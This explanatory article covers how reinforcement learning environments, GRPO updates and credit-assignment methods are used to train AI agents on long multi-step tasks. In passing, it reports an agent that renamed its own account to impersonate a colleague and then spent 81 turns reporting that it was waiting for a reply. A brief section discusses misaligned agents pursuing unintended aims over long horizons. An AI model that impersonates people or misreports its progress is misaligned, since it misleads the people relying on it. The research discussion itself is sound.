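# Building reinforcement learning environments and rewards for long multi-step agentic tasks

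## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and how does a model learn in one?

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. AI companies apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after first training them to predict text. A reinforcement learning environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a code repository or a mock shopping site. It determines which actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them. A model that chooses actions and sees their effects is called an agent.

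Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, and they describe creating environments and tasks as a key bottleneck in improving models. Following a single task from beginning to end helps show why.

### Fixing one bug

Suppose a Python library for handling dates had a bug that returned the wrong hour for times just after the clocks change. A user reported it years ago and a programmer fixed it. To turn this episode into a training environment, a builder takes the repository as it stood before the fix, installs it in an isolated container with everything it needs to run, and gives the agent tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.

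The task consists of the instruction to fix the bug and a grader, which turns an attempt into a reward. Here the grader runs the library's tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise it is 0. SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bugs from public repositories, has tasks of this form. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes each task as containing a reported issue, a snapshot of the repository, a reference fix, a working installation and the scripts that run the tests. The most used subset of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 hand-checked tasks from 12 Python repositories.

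The agent's first response might be a command to search the code for the word "timezone", and the environment returns a list of files. One response from the agent and the result from the environment make up a turn. On the next turn the agent opens a file, and on the one after that it runs a failing test and gets an error message. Perhaps thirty turns later, it submits a change and the tests run. The whole attempt, from first action to final score, is a rollout. The reward is sparse because no step along the way adds to or subtracts from the score by itself. The length of the task is its horizon, though "horizon" has several meanings.

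People use these terms more loosely in practice. Barber and Denain note that some people in the industry call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a whole collection of containers. In older reinforcement learning theory, the reward was also part of the environment. A rollout is called a "trial" in Anthropic's guidance on testing agents, and often a "trajectory" or "episode" in research papers.

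### One update with GRPO

A training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

Suppose the model tries to fix the date bug eight times, each time from a fresh copy of the repository. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight rollouts differ. Two pass the tests and six fail, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected for this model on this task. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43,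 so that groups with wide and narrow spreads of scores have comparable weight.

| | Reward | Minus group average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 successes | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The successes were rarer than the failures, so each one counts for more. Across the group the advantages sum to zero.

The training program then updates the model's weights. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For every token the model wrote in the eight rollouts, the program calculates the small weight change that would have made that token more probable, and scales the change by the rollout's advantage. This makes tokens from the two successful attempts more likely in similar situations and tokens from the six failures less likely. The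 program keeps the update small in two ways. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one of the failed attempts found the right file and diagnosed the fault correctly, but then made a typo in the fix on turn 28, the diagnosis gets the same negative advantage as the typo. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tries to judge each token separately by using a critic, a second learned model that predicts the final reward from any point in the rollout. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because a critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score.

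If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every reward minus the average is 0, and the model doesn't change. The same happens when all eight succeed, because 1 minus 1 is 0 for each of them. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. How often a group has no differences depends on the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeed. At a pass rate of 25%, about 10% of groups of eight consist entirely of failures. At 2%, about 85% do, and the computing time spent on them is wasted.

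As one remedy, *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, proposed sampling more tasks than needed and discarding the uniform groups. This gives every update a full set of usable comparisons, but *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that the extra sampling makes training less efficient.

The example is close to real practice. In *FC-SWE*, a study from Nvidia and Tsinghua University, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 4,518 repository tasks with tests that gave a score of 0 or 1. Each update of their GRPO baseline used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 rollouts. They compared each attempt with the average of the other seven, which in the example above would turn +0.75 into +0.86 before scaling. Only tokens the model had written counted towards the update, not file contents or error messages. On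 SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were not used for training, the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt rose from 27.9% to 38.9%.

### From single answers to long tasks

The current wave of this kind of training began with mathematics, which needs almost no environment. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to reason. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, it averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

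OpenAI disclosed little about its method. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a training method that used GRPO with 16 answers per question. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, plus a formatting check. The method needed no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

In both cases a rollout is one turn. The model thinks, answers, and a rule checks the answer. Agents are trained with much the same arithmetic, but the world replies between one response and the next, and the replies depend on what the agent has already done. An edit on turn 5 is still in the file on turn 50. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment (the problem of working out which actions in an attempt caused its success or failure), gives these typical sizes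 for one rollout:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Simulated websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Bugs in code repositories (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

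These are rough ranges from published research, and newer tests exceed them. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) is a benchmark that gives a coding agent a series of large requests on one codebase, with a budget of several hours for each. The reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines. A single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of such a rollout has to be spread over a great many actions, which makes it much harder to learn from.

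### Three kinds of length

The table shows that a task's horizon can be measured in tokens or in turns, and that a task can be long by one measure and short by the other. A hard contest problem can take 30,000 tokens in one turn, while a shopping agent may use fewer tokens over twenty turns. The number of turns also depends on how the agent works. An agent that puts ten commands into one script uses one turn, but it would use ten if it sent them separately.

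The third meaning is human working time. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times people with the relevant skills as they do a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model runs, which could be ten minutes or all night for a four-hour task.

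Human time can diverge from turns and tokens in either direction. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. They also set the bar at 50% success, but measured length in steps, each consisting of one look-up and one addition. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A person who needed five seconds a step would take about three hours. The date bug might go the other way, since an engineer could spend a day tracking down a fault that takes one line to fix, while an agent that guesses right could finish in a dozen turns. So a claim that models' horizon has doubled is hard to interpret without its unit. Turns and tokens matter most for what training costs and how well it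 works, while human time matters most for what the trained model is good for.

### Coherence

Long tasks require coherence, which short tasks barely test. Coherence is the ability to keep to one aim over many steps without drifting, contradicting earlier work or losing track. For example, an agent that established on turn 6 that the date library mishandles clock changes should still be repairing that on turn 60, without having rewritten an unrelated module or undone its own fix because it forgot why it made it.

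Coherence would just be reliability on each step, repeated, if errors were independent and none could be repaired. A model that gets each step right with probability p would then complete t steps with probability p to the power t. At 99% per step, that is 86% for 15 steps and 37% for 100.

The running-total experiment suggests that a constant error rate per step doesn't fully explain why models fail at long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models of several sizes both the plan and the knowledge they needed, leaving only execution, and had them answer without thinking first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, far lower than 99% reliability per step would give, because accuracy on each step dropped as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models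 did worse on later turns, and more mistakes did more damage. The decline therefore came partly from the models' own past errors, in addition to the length of the text.

This effect shows that accuracy on an isolated step can poorly predict accuracy on the same step late in a task. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided it, so it does not seem to be a fixed limit of language models. Adding numbers also does not test whether an agent can keep pursuing its goal when a search returns something distracting.

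"Incoherence" also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same task at least 30 times and measured how much of their error came from inconsistency between attempts. This "error-incoherence" is zero if a model breaks the same tests every time and high if it breaks different ones each time. They found that failures became less consistent as reasoning and sequences of actions grew longer. But comparing repeated attempts cannot by itself show whether an agent drifted within one of them, because an agent that drifted in exactly the same way in all 30 runs would count as perfectly coherent. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the study shifts between its technical definition and the everyday meaning of the word, and the complaint is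 fair on the definition given above.

### Why the pace matters

Coherence is most of what makes an agent useful for long projects, but it also increases the harm a model can do if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its makers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues point out that the classic worry about misalignment in AI safety research assumes a system that keeps optimising for the wrong aim over a long horizon. A model that becomes incoherent after twenty steps can still do damage, such as deleting a database, but it cannot carry out a plan that takes weeks of consistent work.

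The speed at which coherence grows matters because people correct problems after seeing them. If it grows gradually, each generation of models can handle slightly longer tasks than the last, and bad behaviour has a fair chance of appearing first in agents too limited to get far with it. Developers then have time to repair their graders and tighten their monitoring. They would have much less time after a step change, meaning a gain within about one model generation that lies well above the earlier trend. They could suddenly be relying on safeguards built for agents that work for an hour to control agents that work for a month.

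Training a model on long tasks requires elaborate environments, careful graders and many attempts, all of which take time and money. This could make the model's coherence on long tasks improve gradually. But coherence might still jump if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, or if models learn to build the environments themselves.

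## Why does one reward at the end teach so little over hundreds of steps?

Agents complete longer tasks less often, so on long tasks most attempts earn the same score of 0. When an attempt does earn a different score, training has only that one number for judging every action in the attempt. The score also provides very little information relative to the computing time spent producing it. These problems have different causes, so an agent can face one without the others. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on attempts a million tokens long has plenty of successes to learn from, but it still gets only one pass or fail result per million tokens.

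### Success becomes rare

If errors are independent and every one is fatal, the pass rate p on a task of T steps is q^T, where q is the reliability per step. GRPO needs a mixed group, with both successes and failures. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At 99% reliability per step, this gives:

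| Steps | Pass rate | Attempts per success | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 64 is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | 33% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 150 | 5% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Larger groups help only modestly. Going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times as much computing, but the task length at which a third of groups are mixed rises only from 300 steps to 500. At this reliability, every 69 extra steps halve the pass rate and so double the attempts needed for one success. Small gains in reliability make much longer tasks feasible, since an agent at 99.9% per step would pass 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

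*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the training update itself. In its simplified model, an update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the pass rate. To keep that ratio steady, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially with task length. The improvement available from a perfectly measured update also shrinks exponentially, so extra attempts do not fully make up for the length.

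### How real errors differ from the formula

An agent that runs the tests and sees its fix fail can try again, so an error doesn't always ruin the task. If it repairs half its errors, the share of steps that do lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the pass rate at 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 8%.

Half is a plausible figure. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within agents' attempts and found that the agents recovered from 57% of the later errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the attempts where they recovered from every error, compared with 21% where they recovered from none. Some of that gap may exist because easier tasks are also easier to recover in. Still, the 21% shows that an attempt can succeed despite an unrepaired error.

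Errors also tend to follow other errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 attempts at software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake. In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one.

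The effect of clustering on the pass rate depends on what one holds fixed. If 1% of all steps are wrong but the errors bunch together to this degree, fewer attempts contain any error at all, and the pass rate goes up. If 1% is instead the chance of a first error, bunching leaves the number of error-free attempts unchanged and makes the others harder to rescue. The table takes the first reading:

| With 1% of steps wrong | Pass rate at 500 steps | Groups of 64 mixed | Pass rate at 1,000 steps | Groups of 64 mixed |
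|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent, all fatal | 0.7% | 34% | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| Errors clustered, all fatal | 4.8% | 96% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Errors independent, half repaired | 8.2% | nearly 100% | 0.7% | 35% |

Repair and clustering can make a 500-step task usable for training when it would be unusable under the simple formula. But as long as each step has some fixed chance of an error that the agent never fixes, they slow the decline without changing its shape.

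Longer tasks can also introduce new difficulties, which push the pass rate below what the formula predicts. Motwani and colleagues chained school arithmetic problems so that each one needed the answer to the one before. Their small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 83% of single problems, so independent errors would give 57% on chains of three and 39% on chains of five. It actually solved 20% and 4%. They attribute the gap to skills that a single problem never requires, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Another possible cause is that models tend to do worse after seeing their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them fit this pattern, although they warn that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

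Errors that cluster by task are the most misleading for someone choosing training tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, for an average of 99%. At 500 steps, it passes 61% of the first half and 0.007% of the second. The overall pass rate of 30% seems suitable for training, but the model learns almost nothing from the second half because those tasks almost never produce a group with both passes and failures.

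### One score covers every action

GRPO and PPO are both policy gradient methods. In its simplest form, a policy gradient method estimates from each attempt how to change the model's weights:

change = (R − b) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

R is the reward and b is the baseline, or expected reward, which GRPO estimates with the group's average. Each s is the weight change that would make one of the agent's actions more probable. The advantage, R − b, multiplies every s equally, so in Zhang's example, when one tool call at turn 3 is wrong, the update penalizes dozens of correct later calls as much as the wrong one.

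*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. GRPO would give the renaming the same penalty as each report of waiting.

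Early faults like this seem to be common in failed attempts. In the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the attempt and didn't show until most of the rest had passed. They used a language model to annotate the failures and looked only at systems of several cooperating agents, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

The group average is a poor baseline for actions after such a fault. In the date-bug example, the average was 0.25. Once an agent has deleted the file it needed, its real chance of success might be zero, but GRPO still scores each later action at −0.25. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this fixed baseline as one of two sources of noise in long interactions. The other is rare actions, which can produce disproportionately large weight changes.

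Training still works on average, because helpful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, but the averaging takes many attempts. If reading the failing test before editing raises the pass rate from 50% to 51%, then even with 5,000 attempts that include this step and 5,000 that don't, the expected difference in pass rate is only as large as its standard error. The same lesson recurs across many tasks, so a model can pool the evidence, but the more actions contribute to a result, the smaller the effect of each one tends to be.

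The noise also grows with the length of the task. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the standard argument that, if the reward depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the sum s₁ + … + s_T. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to T. By this reasoning, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action at 100 turns is roughly a hundredth of its single-turn value. This ratio is based on variances, so the typical error is ten times as large, and averaging it back down to the single-turn level takes a hundred times as many attempts.

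This growth needs several assumptions:

- The individual terms must not shrink as attempts get longer.
- The variance of the reward must stay about the same, as it would if builders chose longer tasks with the same pass rate. If the pass rate falls towards zero, the reward varies less and so does the estimate, but the signal shrinks faster than the noise.
- Every action must receive the full final score. Discounting, which gives an action less credit for rewards that come much later, reduces the effective number of steps. So does a critic. Both can bias the estimate when early actions have lasting effects.

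*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument with evolution strategies, which should not suffer from this growth. The method adds random noise to the model's weights, runs whole attempts, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. Each random change applies to an entire attempt, so there is no sum over actions. On Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 blanks, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning. With 15 blanks, it was 12.5 percentage points ahead of the best GRPO run. This matches the prediction, but the test had 32 puzzles for each number of blanks, so the lead was four puzzles.

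Noise can also make training collapse. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, observed models that improved for hundreds of updates, then collapsed as the updates suddenly became much larger. They traced the collapse to high variance. With a baseline that changes from token to token, they matched the results of 32-attempt groups using groups of 4, which suggests that much of the computing spent on large groups only averages out noise.

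In theory, how much a learner can learn from a single final score depends on what the score measures. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyses learning from a fixed record of past attempts. If the final score is the sum of many small scores that the learner can't see, hiding them multiplies the bound by only the task's length, T. But if the score is 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^T attempts. A bug fix that has to pass every test is closer to the second case. However, the 2^T result is a worst case and assumes the learner starts with no idea which steps are good, whereas a pre-trained language model starts with many such ideas.

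### At most one bit per attempt

A pass or fail carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin, and it carries that much only at a pass rate of 50%. In general it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which comes to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25% and 0.14 bits at 2%. An agent that nearly always fails finds out little by failing again. Dividing by the length of the attempt gives the information per million tokens:

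| Attempt | Tokens | Bits per million tokens at a 50% pass rate | Bits per million tokens at a 2% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 500 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Contest mathematics | 10,000 | 100 | 14 |
| Bug in a repository | 131,000 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Long agentic task | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.14 |

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token, because it predicts the token and then sees what it was. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this yields about 3 bits per token for most of training. For long tasks, Ord used METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that each attempt took around a million tokens of output, which would yield about 3 million bits in pre-training. On these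 figures, a model gets roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing from such tasks as from pre-training. Ord expects this to make models narrower, so that they excel at whatever companies train them on but develop fewer unplanned abilities.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in *bits per sample* (2025) that the gap between learning from the right answer and learning from a pass or fail depends on the model's pass rate, p. The right answer gives −log₂ p bits, so it gives the most to a model that rarely succeeds, while a pass or fail gives that model the least. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the right answer gives about 17 bits and a pass or fail gives 0.0002. At 50%, each gives one bit. Patel argues that models need about the same amount of computing for each tenfold rise in pass rate, which would make reinforcement learning competitive only at the very end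 of training, when the pass rate is already high.

Yet reinforcement learning works, and quickly. Both writers grant that some bits are more useful than others, which is part of the explanation. For learning to fix bugs, whether the agent fixed the bug matters more than the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, notes that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten updates. It argues that this is possible because pre-training has already supplied nearly everything the task requires, so the remaining change is small and the few bits the reward provides are all relevant to it.

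In the coding study by Liufu and colleagues, one pass through the 4,518 tasks, with eight attempts at each, yields at most about 36,000 bits of reward signal, or 4.5 kilobytes. Even ten passes would yield less data than a typical photograph contains, yet the share of bugs their model fixed rose by 11 percentage points.

The post's other main piece of evidence is weaker. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though every token is a target, so the post concludes that the objective matters more than the number of bits. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed, and imitation also gets at most one bit per attempt.

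Counting bits is therefore a bad way to predict how much a model will improve at something it can already sometimes do. It is better for predicting that a model cannot learn things far from its current abilities this way. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning starts. AI companies often reach that rate with mid-training, an extra round of text prediction on examples of the behaviour they want.

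### Why builders want pass rates above 2 or 3%

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the current model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The mixed-group formula explains most of this. A group of 64 attempts has mixed scores 86% of the time when the pass rate is 3%, 73% when it is 2%, and 27% when it is 0.5%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 6% of groups have mixed scores, so nearly all the computing is wasted.

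Updates also become erratic at low pass rates. When one attempt in 64 succeeds, GRPO's usual scaling gives it an advantage of +7.9 and each failure −0.13. The update then depends heavily on that one attempt, including its pointless detours and any luck or cheating that helped it succeed.

A single reward at the end also may not show a builder whether a task is possible. If the true pass rate is 2%, there is more than a one-in-four chance that 64 attempts will all fail. A builder who sees only failures can't tell a hard task from a broken one without asking a person to solve it.

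The threshold is a rule of thumb, and it changes as the model improves. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the tasks at 0% become learnable after enough training. A builder might then drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A pass or fail still carries 0.88 bits of information at that rate, so the reason to drop the task is probably that harder tasks make better use of the compute.

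A model that clears the threshold may still not learn. Motwani and colleagues trained a model that started with a pass rate of 3.6% on chains of five arithmetic problems. After it trained only on chains of that length, its pass rate fell to 1.5%.

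## How can credit be given to the steps that earned it?

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it takes many attempts to separate a correct diagnosis from the bad edit that followed it. Finer-grained methods estimate how much each action changed the agent's chance of success. Zhang counts 56 of these methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. Different methods can produce very different estimates for the same attempt.

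### One failed attempt, scored three ways

Suppose again that a model makes eight attempts at the date bug and two succeed. One of the six failures lasts ten turns, and the agent has found the cause of the bug by turn 4. On turn 5, instead of making a small fix, it rewrites a function that the rest of the library depends on, and tests that used to pass now fail. It spends the remaining turns patching the damage. The numbers below are invented.

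| Turn | Action | GRPO credit | Critic's predicted chance of success before the turn | Critic's credit | Attempts in the same state (successes) | Same-state credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "timezone" | −0.25 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 8 (2) | −0.25 |
| 2 | Opens the right file | −0.25 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 5 (2) | −0.40 |
| 3 | Runs the failing test | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 (2) | −0.50 |
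| 4 | Traces the wrong hour to its cause | −0.25 | 0.50 | +0.17 | 4 (2) | −0.50 |
| 5 | Rewrites the shared function | −0.25 | 0.67 | −0.57 | 3 (2) | −0.67 |
| 6–9 | Patches the damage | −0.25 each | 0.10 | 0 each | 1 (0) | none |
| 10 | Submits | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1 (0) | none |

GRPO charges the same −0.25 to every turn.

With a critic, each turn's credit is the change in the predicted chance of success. The search and the diagnosis get positive credit even though the attempt failed, and turn 5 gets most of the negative credit. The credits for the ten turns add up to −0.25, whereas GRPO assigns −0.25 to every turn.

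A same-state comparison subtracts from an attempt's reward the average reward of all attempts that passed through the same state, meaning the same files and the same last reply from the environment. This attempt scored 0, so none of its turns can get positive credit, but good actions can still get it through other attempts. Five attempts saw the same search results on turn 2, and four of them opened the right file. Two of those four succeeded, so opening the right file earns 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = +0.4 in total, while the one attempt that opened a different file gets −0.4. From turn 6 on, no other attempt is in the same state as this one, so no comparison is possible.

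### Critics and generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually turns a critic's predictions into credit with generalised advantage estimation:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before turn t, and r_t is the reward on that turn, which is 0 before the last turn. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit an action gets for what happens on later turns.

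The table uses γ = 1 and λ = 0, so any error in the critic's predictions directly affects the credit. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the turn. Turn 5 would then get −0.67, as it does in the same-state comparison. Using λ = 1 relies less on the critic, but each action gets credit or blame for all the luck that comes after it.

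Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether an ordinary PPO critic can tell better actions from worse ones. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a mock online shop. From the same point partway through a task, they tried several actions and ran the task to the end several times after each. They then checked how often the critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as the results. Its accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task and was close to chance for the most distant third of the points. A critic is therefore least reliable on early actions, which GRPO also handles badly.

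Their own method, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict whether the task will succeed, and gives this prediction more weight when it has recently been accurate. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Average success over four tries was 26.7% with PPO, 31.7% with GRPO and 49.1% with SCALE. SCALE took about as long per update as GRPO. Without the success prediction, SCALE still reached 39.9%, so the prediction explains only part of its lead over PPO.

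### Process reward models

A process reward model scores intermediate steps. For mathematics, people can mark each line of a solution as right or wrong, but this is expensive. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, automates the marking. It has a model finish the solution several times from each step, and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. VinePPO uses the same idea without training a separate scorer. It estimates V(s_t), the value of state s_t, as the average reward of K continuations from that state.

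Continuing an agent's task K times from every turn requires a working environment in the right state each time, whereas a mathematical argument can be continued from its text alone. AgentPRM avoids this by training its process reward model on the differences between successive predictions, which makes the model effectively a critic. AgentPRM reports needing an eighth as many samples.

Credit is hard to assign mainly because many of an agent's steps have no clear right answer when the agent takes them. For example, whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. SWEET-RL, from Meta, gives its critic information that the agent lacks, such as the reference answer and the rest of the attempt. This makes steps easier to judge, but someone must supply a reference answer, and the critic may penalize the agent for not doing something it couldn't have known to do.

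Adding up step scores also lets a model collect points on safe, easy steps and still get the answer wrong. A method called PURE therefore values a position by the lowest score among the steps still to come instead of the sum of their scores.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, the standard same-state method. Running extra attempts from every state would cost too much, so GiGPO waits until a group of attempts is complete and looks for states that happen to recur. It then adds two advantages:

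A_t = A_attempt + ω × A_step

A_attempt is the usual GRPO advantage. A_step compares the discounted reward that followed this action with the average for all actions taken from the same state, and ω sets the weight of A_step. Because of the discount, an action that leads to success in three turns scores higher than one that leads to success in ten.

GiGPO needs no critic and no extra attempts, but it needs states to recur. States often recur in a simulated kitchen or on a shop's results page, but in a code repository, two attempts rarely have identical files after a few edits. The method also usually matches states by what the agent last saw, so it can match states with different histories. For example, two agents may be looking at the same checkout page while one has the wrong item in its basket.

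GiGPO gives A_attempt and A_step the same relative weight on every turn. GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), varies it:

A_t = (1 − w_t) × A_attempt + w_t × A_step, where w_t = min(0.5 + 0.25c_t, 1)

Here c_t measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to the average for that attempt. If the model could easily have responded differently, its choice is more likely to have mattered, so GACA relies more on the local comparison.

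On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on A_attempt alone gave 85.9% success, and training on A_step alone gave 84.6%. The best fixed mixture gave 93.1%, and GACA gave 96.9%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the turns of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%. GACA's calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second update.

The evidence for mixing the two signals is stronger than the evidence for varying the mixture. GACA beats the best fixed mixture by about five of the 128 test tasks, and its score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run.

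### Judging actions with hindsight

Another approach is to compare an action's probability before and after the outcome is known. Suppose an agent takes an action 20% of the time in a given state, but took it in 60% of the attempts that succeeded from there. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of 3 means success is three times as likely after this action as it is on average from that state.

HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced, has the model estimate this ratio itself. After a successful attempt, the training program puts the outcome into the model's input and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. It divides this by the average for all actions in the attempt:

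ρ_t = π_hindsight(a_t) / average of π_hindsight over the attempt

The program multiplies the discounted reward by ρ_t, normalises the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage. The scoring doesn't require the model to generate new text, and took 8.3% of training time.

HCAPO's division departs from the theory because Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. An action that the model would take 99% of the time, whether or not it is shown the outcome, should have a ratio of 1, but HCAPO gives it an above-average score because other actions in the attempt were less certain. As Zhang points out, the whole estimate also reflects the model's assumptions about the task. If an agent succeeded by luck, knowing that it succeeded doesn't show which actions helped.

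With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO reached success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO reached 90.8% and 72.8%, and HCAPO's lead over it on both tests is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Credit from the agent's own summaries

On long tasks an agent can run out of room for its history, so many agents periodically replace the history with a summary. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, a research paper from Meta, use these summaries to assign credit. The agent has to cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The training program looks for similar cited turns in other attempts at the same task, and multiplies each turn's advantage by a weight:

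- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit, and more still if several successful attempts and no failed ones cite it.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears.
- In a failed attempt, a turn gets a larger penalty if several failed attempts and no successful ones cite it.

Checking the citations against results is necessary because a model could otherwise cite everything.

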